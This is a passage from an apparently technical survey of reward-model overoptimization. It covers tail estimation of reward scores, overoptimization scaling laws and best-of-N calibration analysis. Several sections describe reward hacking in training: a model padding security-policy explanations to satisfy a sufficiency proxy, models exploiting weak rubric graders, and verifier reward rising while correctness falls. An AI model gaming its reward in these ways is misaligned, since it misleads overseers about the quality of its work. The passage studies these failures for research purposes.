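The tail of the proxy's error matters most in the models above, but observing it requires measuring the goal. Scores are much easier to collect, so researchers have mostly examined their tails. They have usually found light upper tails, but this is weaker evidence about the errors than it may seem.

### Estimating a tail from a sample

A quantile plot compares a sample of scores with a reference distribution, such as the normal, by plotting each score against the reference value of the same rank. The points form a straight line if the scores have the same shape as the reference distribution, whatever their average and spread. If the upper end bends above the line, the scores' upper tail is heavier than the reference distribution's.

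A log-survival plot shows the logarithm of the share of scores above x. The curve is straight for an exponential tail and flattens for a heavier one. If x is also on a logarithmic scale, a power law gives a straight line with slope −a. Both plots are judged by eye and from few points, since a sample of 30,000 scores has only 30 in its top 0.1%.

The Hill estimator gives a number instead. It assumes that the tail follows a power law above some cutoff c, and it estimates the tail index a from the k largest values, x₁ to x_k:

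1/a ≈ [ln(x₁/c) + ln(x₂/c) + … + ln(x_k/c)] / k,

where c is the next largest value. The formula works because, for a power law, the logarithm of x/c is exponential with mean 1/a.

Suppose the five largest scores in a sample are 20, 10, 8, 5 and 4. With k = 4, the cutoff is 4, and the natural logarithms of the four larger scores divided by the cutoff are 1.61, 0.92, 0.69 and 0.22. Their average is 0.86, and its reciprocal, the estimated tail index, is 1.2. With k = 2, the cutoff is 8, the average is 0.57 and the estimated index is 1.8. Both estimates are very uncertain, because the standard error of each average is about 1/√k of its value.

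The estimate also depends on the scale's zero point. Adding 10 to every score in the example raises the estimated index for k = 4 from 1.2 to 2.8. Developers usually train reward models only on differences between scores, which leaves the zero point arbitrary.

The usual safeguard is to repeat the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it stays constant. The table gives the value of 1/a that the estimator approaches in very large samples from three known distributions.

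| Share of the sample used | Power law, a = 5 | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Top 1% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

For the two light-tailed distributions, the estimate drifts towards zero so slowly that at any single cutoff it looks like the estimate for a power law. A large k makes this worse, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) warns, because it includes values from the body of the distribution, where a power law no longer holds.

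Another method avoids the problem of the zero point by using only the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. As *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) explains, the distribution of these excesses y approaches, under broad conditions, a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ describes the tail. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with index 1/ξ, a negative ξ means an upper bound, and ξ = 0 means the excesses are exponentially distributed. Like the limit families for maxima, ξ can't always distinguish heavy tails from light ones, because it is zero for both the light-tailed normal and the heavy-tailed lognormal.

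With n scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. For a tail index of 5 (ξ = 0.20) and 100 such scores, the standard error is 0.12, which is too large to distinguish ξ from zero with 95% confidence. Distinguishing a tail index of 30 from an exponential tail takes about 3,700 scores above the threshold, or about 370,000 scored answers if the threshold is the top 1%.

### The 2024 measurements

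Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark. One was a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on the language model Pythia, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion parameters. They collected scores for 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, each starting from five random tokens.

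The Pythia-based model's scores for random text looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the model-written text. The latter were skewed to the left, the points in their exponential quantile plot bent downwards, and their Hill estimate never stabilized. All three observations suggest a light upper tail.

It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random text were heavy-tailed. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier in the exponential quantile plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate of 1/a was about 0.20 over part of its range, which would mean a tail index of 5, but it fluctuated elsewhere. An exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, also gives 0.20 when measured from its lower end if the estimator uses the top 470 or so of 30,000 scores (about 1.6%). Kwa and colleagues judged the estimate consistent with a light tail.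 They also gave more weight to the model-written text, because a chat model is a more realistic starting point for optimization than random tokens.

They then searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, but the ones they found scored too low and were too improbable under the chat model to matter for their theorem.

These samples pooled texts with different openings, whereas best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. Pooling can create a heavy tail even if the scores for each prompt are normal, because the spread of scores may differ between prompts. But a heavy tail on a large share of prompts would still appear in the pooled scores, so the light pooled tail is evidence against one. This evidence covers only two small models, both now dated.

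### Measurements within a single prompt

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that the scores of many answers to a single prompt consistently formed two clusters, each roughly normal, under three reward models. Its published examples use 1,024 answers to each of nine school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The paper suggests that the two clusters arise because training pushes preferred and rejected answers apart. It attributes their normal shape to the central limit theorem, since a neural network adds up many terms. That explanation is weak for the tails, because the terms aren't independent and the theorem mainly describes the middle of a distribution.

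Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examine the upper tail most closely, in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They had a small Llama model complete each of two partial answers to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 5,000 times. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, scored the results. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores for each partial answer matched them fairly well, with R² values of 0.985 and 0.971 in the quantile plots. When they fitted only the top 20% of scores to the upper part of a normal distribution, the values rose to 0.996 and 0.999. In nine further cases, the body of the distribution was often skewed or had several peaks, but the fitted normal curve followed the top 20% closely, judging by eye.

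Distributions with heavier tails than a normal can also give an R² near 1 in the same kind of plot. The top 20% of an exact exponential distribution gives 0.975, and a Student-t distribution gives 0.986 with 10 degrees of freedom and 0.999 with 30. The two fits therefore favour a normal tail over an exponential or clearly heavy one, but they can't exclude a power law with a large index.

Li and colleagues use the normal tail to predict the highest score among N answers from a much smaller sample. They compute the mean and variance of the top 10% of scores, and then find the normal distribution whose own top 10% has the same mean and variance. If its mean is μ and its standard deviation is σ, the predicted best-of-N score is

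μ + σ · E(N),

where E(N) is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. Suppose the top 10% of scores have mean 5.51 and variance 0.68. The top 10% of a standard normal distribution have mean 1.755 and variance 0.169. This gives σ = √(0.68/0.169) = 2.0 and μ = 5.51 − 2.0 × 1.755 = 2.0. Since E(1,000) is 3.24, the predicted best-of-1,000 score is 8.5.

The prediction error from a sample of m answers is provably at most of order √(ln N/m), plus a term that vanishes quickly as N grows. Going from N = 1,000 to N = 1,000,000 raises the main term by only 41%. The proof assumes that the tail is exactly normal however far it extends, which a small sample can't establish.

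Their search method also provides some indirect support. It tries several partial answers, predicts the best score each could reach, and spends the remaining samples on the most promising one. With 500 samples per problem, the best scores on the AIME 2024 problems added up to 91.2. Choosing the partial answer with the highest average score instead gave 61.5. Both totals are proxy scores, so they don't show whether the chosen answers were correct.

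Yano and colleagues came closer to measuring the error because they separated the scores of correct and incorrect answers. The scores of incorrect answers are pure error, apart from the arbitrary zero point. They used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. For one set of competition mathematics problems, with answers from a Pythia model, they fitted nine kinds of distribution to the scores. The table shows how often four of these distributions passed a goodness-of-fit test for the smallest Skywork model.

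| Fitted distribution | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 23% |
| Student-t | 44% | 27% |
| Skew normal | 65% | 43% |
| Laplace | 23% | 0% |

The Student-t distribution, which allows heavier tails, fit the scores hardly better than the normal distribution. Allowing skew improved the fit much more. However, these fits are to whole distributions, and judging by the reported likelihoods, each problem contributed only about 500 scores, so the fits provide little evidence about the top 0.1%.

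Summary statistics for three combinations of dataset and language model also give little sign of heavy upper tails. For each reward model, Yano and colleagues compared the lengths of the upper and lower tails, separately for correct and incorrect answers. The upper tail was shorter in 26 of the 36 distributions. But the scores of incorrect answers varied more than those of correct answers in 16 of 18 comparisons. The error therefore isn't independent of the goal, and under the earlier rule for unequal variances, a light tail alone doesn't make such a proxy safe.

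The shape of the true goal's distribution matters too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined gold rewards, which are scores from a fixed reward model that stands in for the true goal. Using 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, chosen without regard to their rewards, it found that the gold rewards for a single prompt need not be normally distributed. This doesn't imply a heavy tail, because a distribution can differ from a normal one in other ways.

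### From the tail of the scores to the tail of the error

Kwa and colleagues regard a light-tailed score distribution as a strong indication that the error is light-tailed. This is correct if the error is independent of the goal. Choose a number c large enough that at least half of all options have a goal value above −c. Any of these options scores above x if its error exceeds x + c, so

P(U > x) ≥ ½ · P(X > x + c).

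The error's upper tail therefore can't be much heavier than the proxy's.

If error and goal value aren't independent, a large error can cancel a very low goal value and leave an ordinary score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that goal and error can both be heavy-tailed while the proxy is light-tailed, but they consider this unusual. It can happen when a reward model fails to detect rare disasters. Suppose a coding agent's work is normally worth between 0 and 10, but an occasional mistake makes it worth −5,000, and the reward model scores the faulty work at 6. The error is then 5,006, even though no score is ever above 10. Such an error doesn't lift bad work above good work, but selecting on the score doesn't remove it.

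A heavy-tailed proxy may have no error. Trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed but measure the goal exactly if the goal is profit. Kwa and colleagues still expect that future rewards based on real-world outcomes could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are so common outside language models.

The units of the score also matter, because a nonlinear rescaling can make a light tail heavy without changing the ranking of answers. A tail index of raw scores describes the error X in U = V + X only if the score and the goal are in the same units, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't ensure that they are.

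We could know the score distribution exactly and still not know whether the highest-scoring answers are good. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and both have normally distributed scores with mean zero, but one group has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 2. At a score of 6, answers from the group with the wider spread outnumber the others by about 365,000 to 1, so nearly all the top-scoring answers come from that group. The overall score distribution is the same whether that group is the correct answers or the incorrect ones.

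Gui and colleagues tested this on real data, using 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. They rated how well each of several measurements predicted where limiting N would improve accuracy on held-out data, using AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen case where a limit helps above one where it doesn't. The spread of the scores in the upper tail had an AUC of 0.355, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but its 95% confidence interval (0.133 to 0.589) includes 0.5, so the data don't show that limits help less often when the tail is wide. Two other measurements did far better, but both require knowing which answers are correct. The accuracy of the highest-scoring answers relative to the average had an AUC of 0.983, and the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly had an AUC of 0.972. Limiting N helped in only 9 of 130 tests, so all these figures rest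 on few positive cases.

Finally, a sample may contain no example of the errors that matter most. If none of 30,000 answers shows a fault, we can be 95% confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 1 answer in 10,000. For a sample of 5,000, the limit is about 1 in 1,700. Gui and colleagues proved that even a much rarer heavy-tailed component eventually determines the outcome of selection. In the earlier KL-penalty example, the faulty answers had a base probability of one in a billion, so we would need to draw about 700 million answers for an even chance of seeing one. Searching for high scores can find some faults that sampling would miss, but Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, so no search can cover them all.

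## Overoptimization scaling laws and what the tail models predict

Optimizing a proxy and measuring what happens to the goal is a more direct test than examining scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the goal. It labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

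As optimization increased, the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the results:

gain in V = d(α − βd) for best-of-N,

gain in V = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The gain is the change in average gold reward from the base distribution. The coefficients α and β are positive and depend on the method and the proxy (α here is not the selected fraction).

The best-of-N curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), and it returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small d.

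"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. It then tested the formula with up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats, and the predictions were accurate.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. As their parameter count grew, the coefficient β fell smoothly while α for reinforcement learning stayed almost constant, so gold reward peaked later and at a higher value. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the optimized model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

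Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same rise or fall in gold reward, so d is not a fair scale for comparing the two methods. Their results looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold reward for a single prompt can fall and then rise. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the highest-scoring of 10 answers under a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 answers was about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

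### Why the gain first grows with √KL

Normal distributions explain the initial rise. As shown earlier, a budget of KL nats can raise the mean of a standard normal distribution by at most √(2 · KL), or 1.41d.

Best-of-N comes close to this limit, because the highest of N normal draws also grows roughly in proportion to d. The average maximum is 1.77 for N = 16, 3.24 for N = 1,000 and 4.27 for N = 60,000. Dividing these averages by d gives nearly constant ratios of 1.30, 1.33 and 1.35. If the goal and proxy are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the goal's average gain is ρ times the proxy's, with each measured in its own standard deviations.

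With exponential or power-law tails, the curve would bend upwards instead, so plotting the proxy score against d also tests the shape of the proxy's tail.

### The curve each error model predicts

The table compares the fitted curves with the predictions for a normally distributed goal under best-of-N or threshold selection.

| Error | Expected goal as d increases | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|
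| Independent, normal | Rises almost in a straight line | No upper limit |
| Independent, Laplace | Rises, then levels off | Above the start |
| Independent, power law | Rises, falls, then flattens out | Back at the start |
| Normal, but only poor options have errors | Can rise, then fall | Can be below the start |
| Fitted best-of-N curve | Rises, then falls faster and faster | Below the start, without limit |
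| Fitted reinforcement learning curve | Rises, then falls, steepening slowly | Below the start, without limit |

Gao and colleagues note that independent normal errors can't explain their results, because under that model the gold reward always rises with the proxy score, whereas in their experiments it sometimes didn't. They attribute the α term partly to regressional Goodhart, which reduces the initial slope, and the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as optimization moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

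An independent heavy-tailed error could produce a peak followed by a decline, but the decline should slow as accuracy approaches its starting level, whereas a parabola's decline gets steeper. In the earlier example, where half of all answers are correct and the errors follow a standard Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, best-of-N accuracy peaks at about 73% near N = 11. It is still about 58% at N = 1,050, where a parabola with its peak at the same divergence would be back at 50%.

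If the goal fell below its starting level, that would be stronger evidence against independence, because selecting on a proxy with independent errors never lowers the expected goal that far. A dependent error can do so within the range that Gao and colleagues studied, even if it is normally distributed. In the earlier example where only options with goal values between −2 and −1 had errors, the expected goal was well below its starting level at 9.2 nats of selection.

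Best-of-N can rarely test this directly. If the gold reward peaks at 4 nats, the parabola returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples to reach, so the unlimited loss in the fitted formula is often an extrapolation. Reinforcement learning can go further. In the language model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training without a penalty lowered the gold reward far below its starting level. But training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the proxy score, so this result doesn't by itself prove that the error depends on the goal.

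The exact formula is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Its experiments used three such methods and seven penalty strengths to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The goal was measured by the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. The win rate generally rose and then fell as the divergence increased, although the largest model showed little or no decline under one method, IPO. With weak penalties, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

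The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The two formulas are hard to tell apart on such data, so a good fit to either is weak evidence for a particular mechanism.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to gaps in the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data compare the first two twice, with each winning once. The training objective then requires only that the probabilities of those two answers change by the same factor. A model that gives each of them half the time meets this requirement, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which appears in neither comparison. This explanation depends on which answers the data cover and makes no assumption about the tail of the error.

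### The light-tail puzzle

Kwa and colleagues proved that optimizing a proxy lets the goal grow without limit if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, yet Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depend on the goal, as the features that make a proxy overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. Alternatively, they suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones don't.

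Gao and colleagues' results count against the last possibility. In their experiments, proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, and the best-of-N scores bent slightly downwards. Between N = 100 and N = 10,000, d increases by about half, but the typical maximum of a Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom nearly triples. If independent errors of that kind had dominated the high scores, the proxy curve should have bent sharply upwards. A power law with a large tail index would be harder to rule out, but it would cause a decline only at a much larger N.

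The theorem describes only the limit of very strong optimization, which explains part of the contradiction. Some independent light-tailed errors, such as those with density e^(−x−√x), cause a temporary or partial decline before that limit, although normal errors never do.

Dependence remains the most plausible explanation for most of the effect. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimization then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. This error grows with length and needn't be heavy-tailed.

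### Changing the kind of error

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones in a setting where a program could calculate the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action, by citing the features of the request that determined the decision. There were only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the program could check every explanation. The true reward was high if the model cited the relevant features and left out the irrelevant ones.

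Training on the true reward for 150 steps raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on policies the model hadn't seen. One faulty proxy checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Extra features never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. The proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667, below its starting level. With another proxy, which ignored irrelevant citations in a different way, the proxy reward ended at 0.974 and the true reward at 0.692.

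Errors that randomly changed which features counted as cited only weakened the learning signal and didn't cause padding. This supports the view that dependence between error and goal matters more than the amount of error, at least in this task. The size of the damage didn't replicate, but in all ten further runs the model trained on the sufficiency proxy ended with a lower true reward than one trained on the exact reward. The gap was more than two standard errors in seven of those runs. This comparison doesn't show whether the proxy-trained model's true reward also fell below its starting level each time.

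Studies of rubrics, which are checklists that a language model uses to grade answers, found a milder pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. Three stronger models graded the same answers for comparison. Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the comparison score levelled off. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong grader, HealthBench performance was still improving when training ended.

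The weak grader's mistakes became more common as training continued. Of the medical criteria it newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three comparison models rejected rose from 39% to 65%, while with the strong grader the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements, or giving credit for a claim the answer never stated. A model can learn to produce answers that cause such mistakes, so the mistakes don't behave like independent noise.

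The comparison models have biases too, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias only shifts a grader's curve up or down, so it can't turn a rising gold curve into a falling one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as true reward plus bias plus random noise, and identifies reward hacking by growth in the average bias. Reward hacking in this sense is broader than overoptimization, because the true reward can keep rising while the bias grows.

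Even a perfect grader can only measure what the rubric covers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in the gold-model experiments, which measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

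### A decline without any tail

A proxy that gives only 0 or 1 has no tail, but training on it can still make answers worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed training on verifiable rewards, where a program accepts or rejects each answer. They assumed the program accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q).

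If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%. Correctness falls whenever the loss from higher q outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. Moya and colleagues observed this in a language model, whose verifier reward rose while its correctness fell.

The selection models in the earlier sections can't produce this result. Best-of-N and the ideal KL-penalized optimizer treat all accepted answers to the same prompt alike, so they leave q unchanged for each prompt and can only raise correctness. Real training adjusts parameters that many answers share. Moya and colleagues identify two effects that can raise q. Wrong answers that the program accepts contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so they can reinforce themselves. A change that raises the probability of correct answers relative to rejected ones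 may also raise the probability of accepted wrong answers even more.

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect the errors from the training records alone, because the program's verdicts are the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct. Someone has to check the correctness of at least some accepted answers. When the researchers added such checks and used them to correct the training updates, the trend in the language model reversed.

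### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, proposes a simple rule for the highest gain achievable with M comparisons.

In its model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible. The optimizer knows the results of M comparisons and has a budget of K nats. Its expected gain is then at most

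σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the √(2 · KL) bound for a normal variable. The limit from M follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other responses, so at best the optimizer finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which is roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

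With p = 0.01, for example, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.87σ, and 300,000 allow at most 4.17σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum by less than half. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the budget beyond 8.7 nats does not raise the maximum further.

An optimizer can provably come close to this upper bound by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. If the labels are accurate, the comparisons give a complete ranking, and the optimizer chooses the highest-ranked admissible response. When M and K are large, the gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of about √2, because ln √M is half of ln M. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins gives the same result for large enough M.

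The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each training prompt. For each trained proxy, the researchers used 128 new prompts to measure the highest average gold reward that best-of-N achieved for any N up to 8,192. They also tested exponential tilting, the ideal form of KL-penalized training.

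A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels were accurate, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. Lines in √M or M fitted much worse. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is less clear. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, ln M explained 99.0% of the variation and √(ln M) explained 99.2%, and with noisy labels ln M was slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better when the labels were accurate. Each fit used only ten trained proxies.

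The theory predicts a ceiling on the gain but not the decline after the peak. Its constructed proxy is the expected gold reward of each response given the comparisons. Any policy's average proxy score therefore equals its average gold reward, so optimizing that proxy more strongly can't lower the average gold reward. Taking this expectation is the same Bayesian correction that removes the optimizer's curse. A decline requires a proxy that deviates from this expectation, as trained reward models do, and the theory doesn't describe how they deviate. The fits also concern only the height of the peak.

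The formula also treats all comparisons alike, although some may be more useful than others. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends mainly on the proxy's accuracy among high-quality answers, and that its average error is less informative. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy at ranking pairs of answers and win rate among models of the same size.

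### Outcomes that the base policy never reaches

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar selection model but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In the model, each possible outcome has an independent true reward, and the environment limits which outcomes an agent can bring about. The designer has to specify the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be reachable.

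The models differ on whether optimizing a meaningless proxy does harm. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, it does not, because any choice made without information about the rewards has the same expected reward as the base policy. Marklund and colleagues assume that random behaviour is much safer than a random achievable outcome. An untrained robot falls over and lies still, whereas a very capable robot with a meaningless goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Optimization can therefore push the true objective well below its starting level even if the proxy's errors aren't heavy-tailed.

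They prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the bound is

(1/p_att) · D,

where p_att is the probability that the agent can bring about a given outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads as often as the designer requires safe results and one that lands heads as often as a random achievable outcome is safe. The factor 1/p_att appears because the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can probably achieve one of them.

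Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the agent can achieve any given outcome with probability one in a million, and the designer requires a safe result half the time. D is then 2.33 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. That amount is not prohibitive, so the claim that safe proxies need an impractical amount of information depends on safe outcomes being far rarer, or individual outcomes being far harder to achieve, than in this example. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

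The bound also assumes that learning the reward of one outcome says nothing about any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes with identical rewards, but argues that the requirement can remain just as large if all outcomes in a group are achievable in the same environments. Real reward models generalize in more complicated ways, which the paper leaves to future work.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, for any positive amount of information, some proxy with no more than that amount improves on the best uninformed policy if optimization is weak enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. When the amount is below the lower bound for safety, optimizing the same proxy without limit leads to a result below the safety threshold. In that case, the goal's expected value rises above its starting level under weak optimization and falls below it under strong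 optimization, as in the curves Gao and colleagues fitted.

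## Best-of-N selection: predicted and measured downturns

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, so a fall in the expected goal value as N grows can't be a side effect of training. Increasing N changes only which of the model's ordinary answers is selected. A single curve therefore determines the expected goal value for every N, and researchers can estimate that curve from a pool of checked answers.

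### From the calibration curve to best-of-N

The curve is the calibration curve Q, the expected goal at each proxy rank τ, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The earlier calculation of KL divergence showed that the winner of N draws has a rank with density Nτ^(N−1). A draw with rank τ wins if the other N − 1 draws all rank lower, which has nothing to do with its own goal value. A winner with rank τ therefore has the same expected goal as any other option of that rank. Averaging over ranks gives

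E_N[V] = ∫ Q(τ) · Nτ^(N−1) dτ, with the integral running from 0 to 1,

where E_N[V] is the expected goal under best-of-N. At N = 1 every rank has the same weight. At N = 64, half of the weight lies in the top 1.1% of ranks.

Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more draw:

E_{N+1}[V] − E_N[V] = ∫ τ^N (1 − τ) dQ(τ).

An extra draw matters only if it beats the current winner, and the expected goal then changes by the difference in Q between their two ranks. The winner moves from below a given rank τ to above it if all N earlier draws lie below τ, which has probability τ^N, and the new draw lies above it, which has probability 1 − τ. The expected change is therefore the slope of Q weighted by τ^N(1 − τ) and integrated over all ranks. This weight is never negative, so the expected goal can fall only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at τ = N/(N + 1), which is 0.99 for the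 hundredth draw, so at large N a decline requires the calibration curve to turn down near the top.

Suppose the expected goal equals the rank, Q(τ) = τ, except in the top 1%, where it is only 0.2. This fault lowers the average goal of a single random draw by just 0.008, to 0.49. Under best-of-N, the expected goal peaks at 0.83 for N = 11, then falls back to 0.49 by N = 100 and to 0.20 by N = 1,000. The decline begins early because each extra draw improves a winner below the top 1% by less and less, while each draw's chance of landing in the faulty top 1% stays the same.

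We can compute the whole best-of-N curve up to N = K from a pool of K answers that have been scored and checked for correctness. If we draw N of them at random without replacement, the answer ranked j from the bottom has the highest score when it is drawn and the other N − 1 come from the j − 1 answers below it. The probability of this is C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N). For example, suppose six answers, from lowest score to highest, are wrong, wrong, right, right, right and wrong. A single random answer is correct 50% of the time. The highest-scoring answer is correct 60% of the time when we draw two, 50% when we draw three, 33% when we draw four, 17% when we draw five and 0% when we draw all six.

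### Four patterns

Gui and colleagues credit this rank description to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* used it to define four patterns. As N grows, the expected goal can rise throughout, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or fall from the start.

Khalaf and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the best-of-N curve turns at most once for any bounded goal, and that these are therefore the only possibilities. Suppose answers are correct only if their rank lies between 0.6 and 0.8 or in the top 0.1%. Accuracy is 20% for a single draw, rises to 30% at N = 3, falls to 3% at N = 24 and then climbs to 63% at N = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The published proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N.

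Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than the calibration curve, Q. If Q has a single peak, so does the expected goal, and the first N at which another draw doesn't help is the best N overall. If Q turns several times, stopping there can miss a later recovery. A curve averaged over many prompts can turn several times even if each prompt's curve turns only once, for instance when easy prompts peak at one rank and hard prompts at another.

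When answers are either right or wrong, the choice between two draws affects accuracy only if exactly one of them is correct. Yano and colleagues point out that accuracy therefore rises from N = 1 to N = 2 exactly when the reward model scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. Reward-model benchmarks usually report this frequency as pairwise accuracy, but it gives little information about accuracy at large N.

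### A contest between two maxima

Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer among the N samples scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one. Yano and colleagues analyse this comparison using extreme value theory. If each group's scores are normal with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, the group's highest score is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). The difference in means matters most at small N. As N grows, the σ term grows while μ stays fixed, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually has the higher top score.

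With normal scores, the calibration curve turns at most once, so the four patterns cover every case except identical distributions.

| Pattern | Second draw | Accuracy at very large N | Scores of correct answers, compared with incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Helps | Approaches 1 | Higher mean, spread at least as large |
| Reward hacking | Helps | Approaches 0 | Higher mean, smaller spread |
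| Reward grokking | Harms | Approaches 1 | Lower mean, larger spread |
| Immediate decline | Harms | Approaches 0 | Lower mean, spread no larger |

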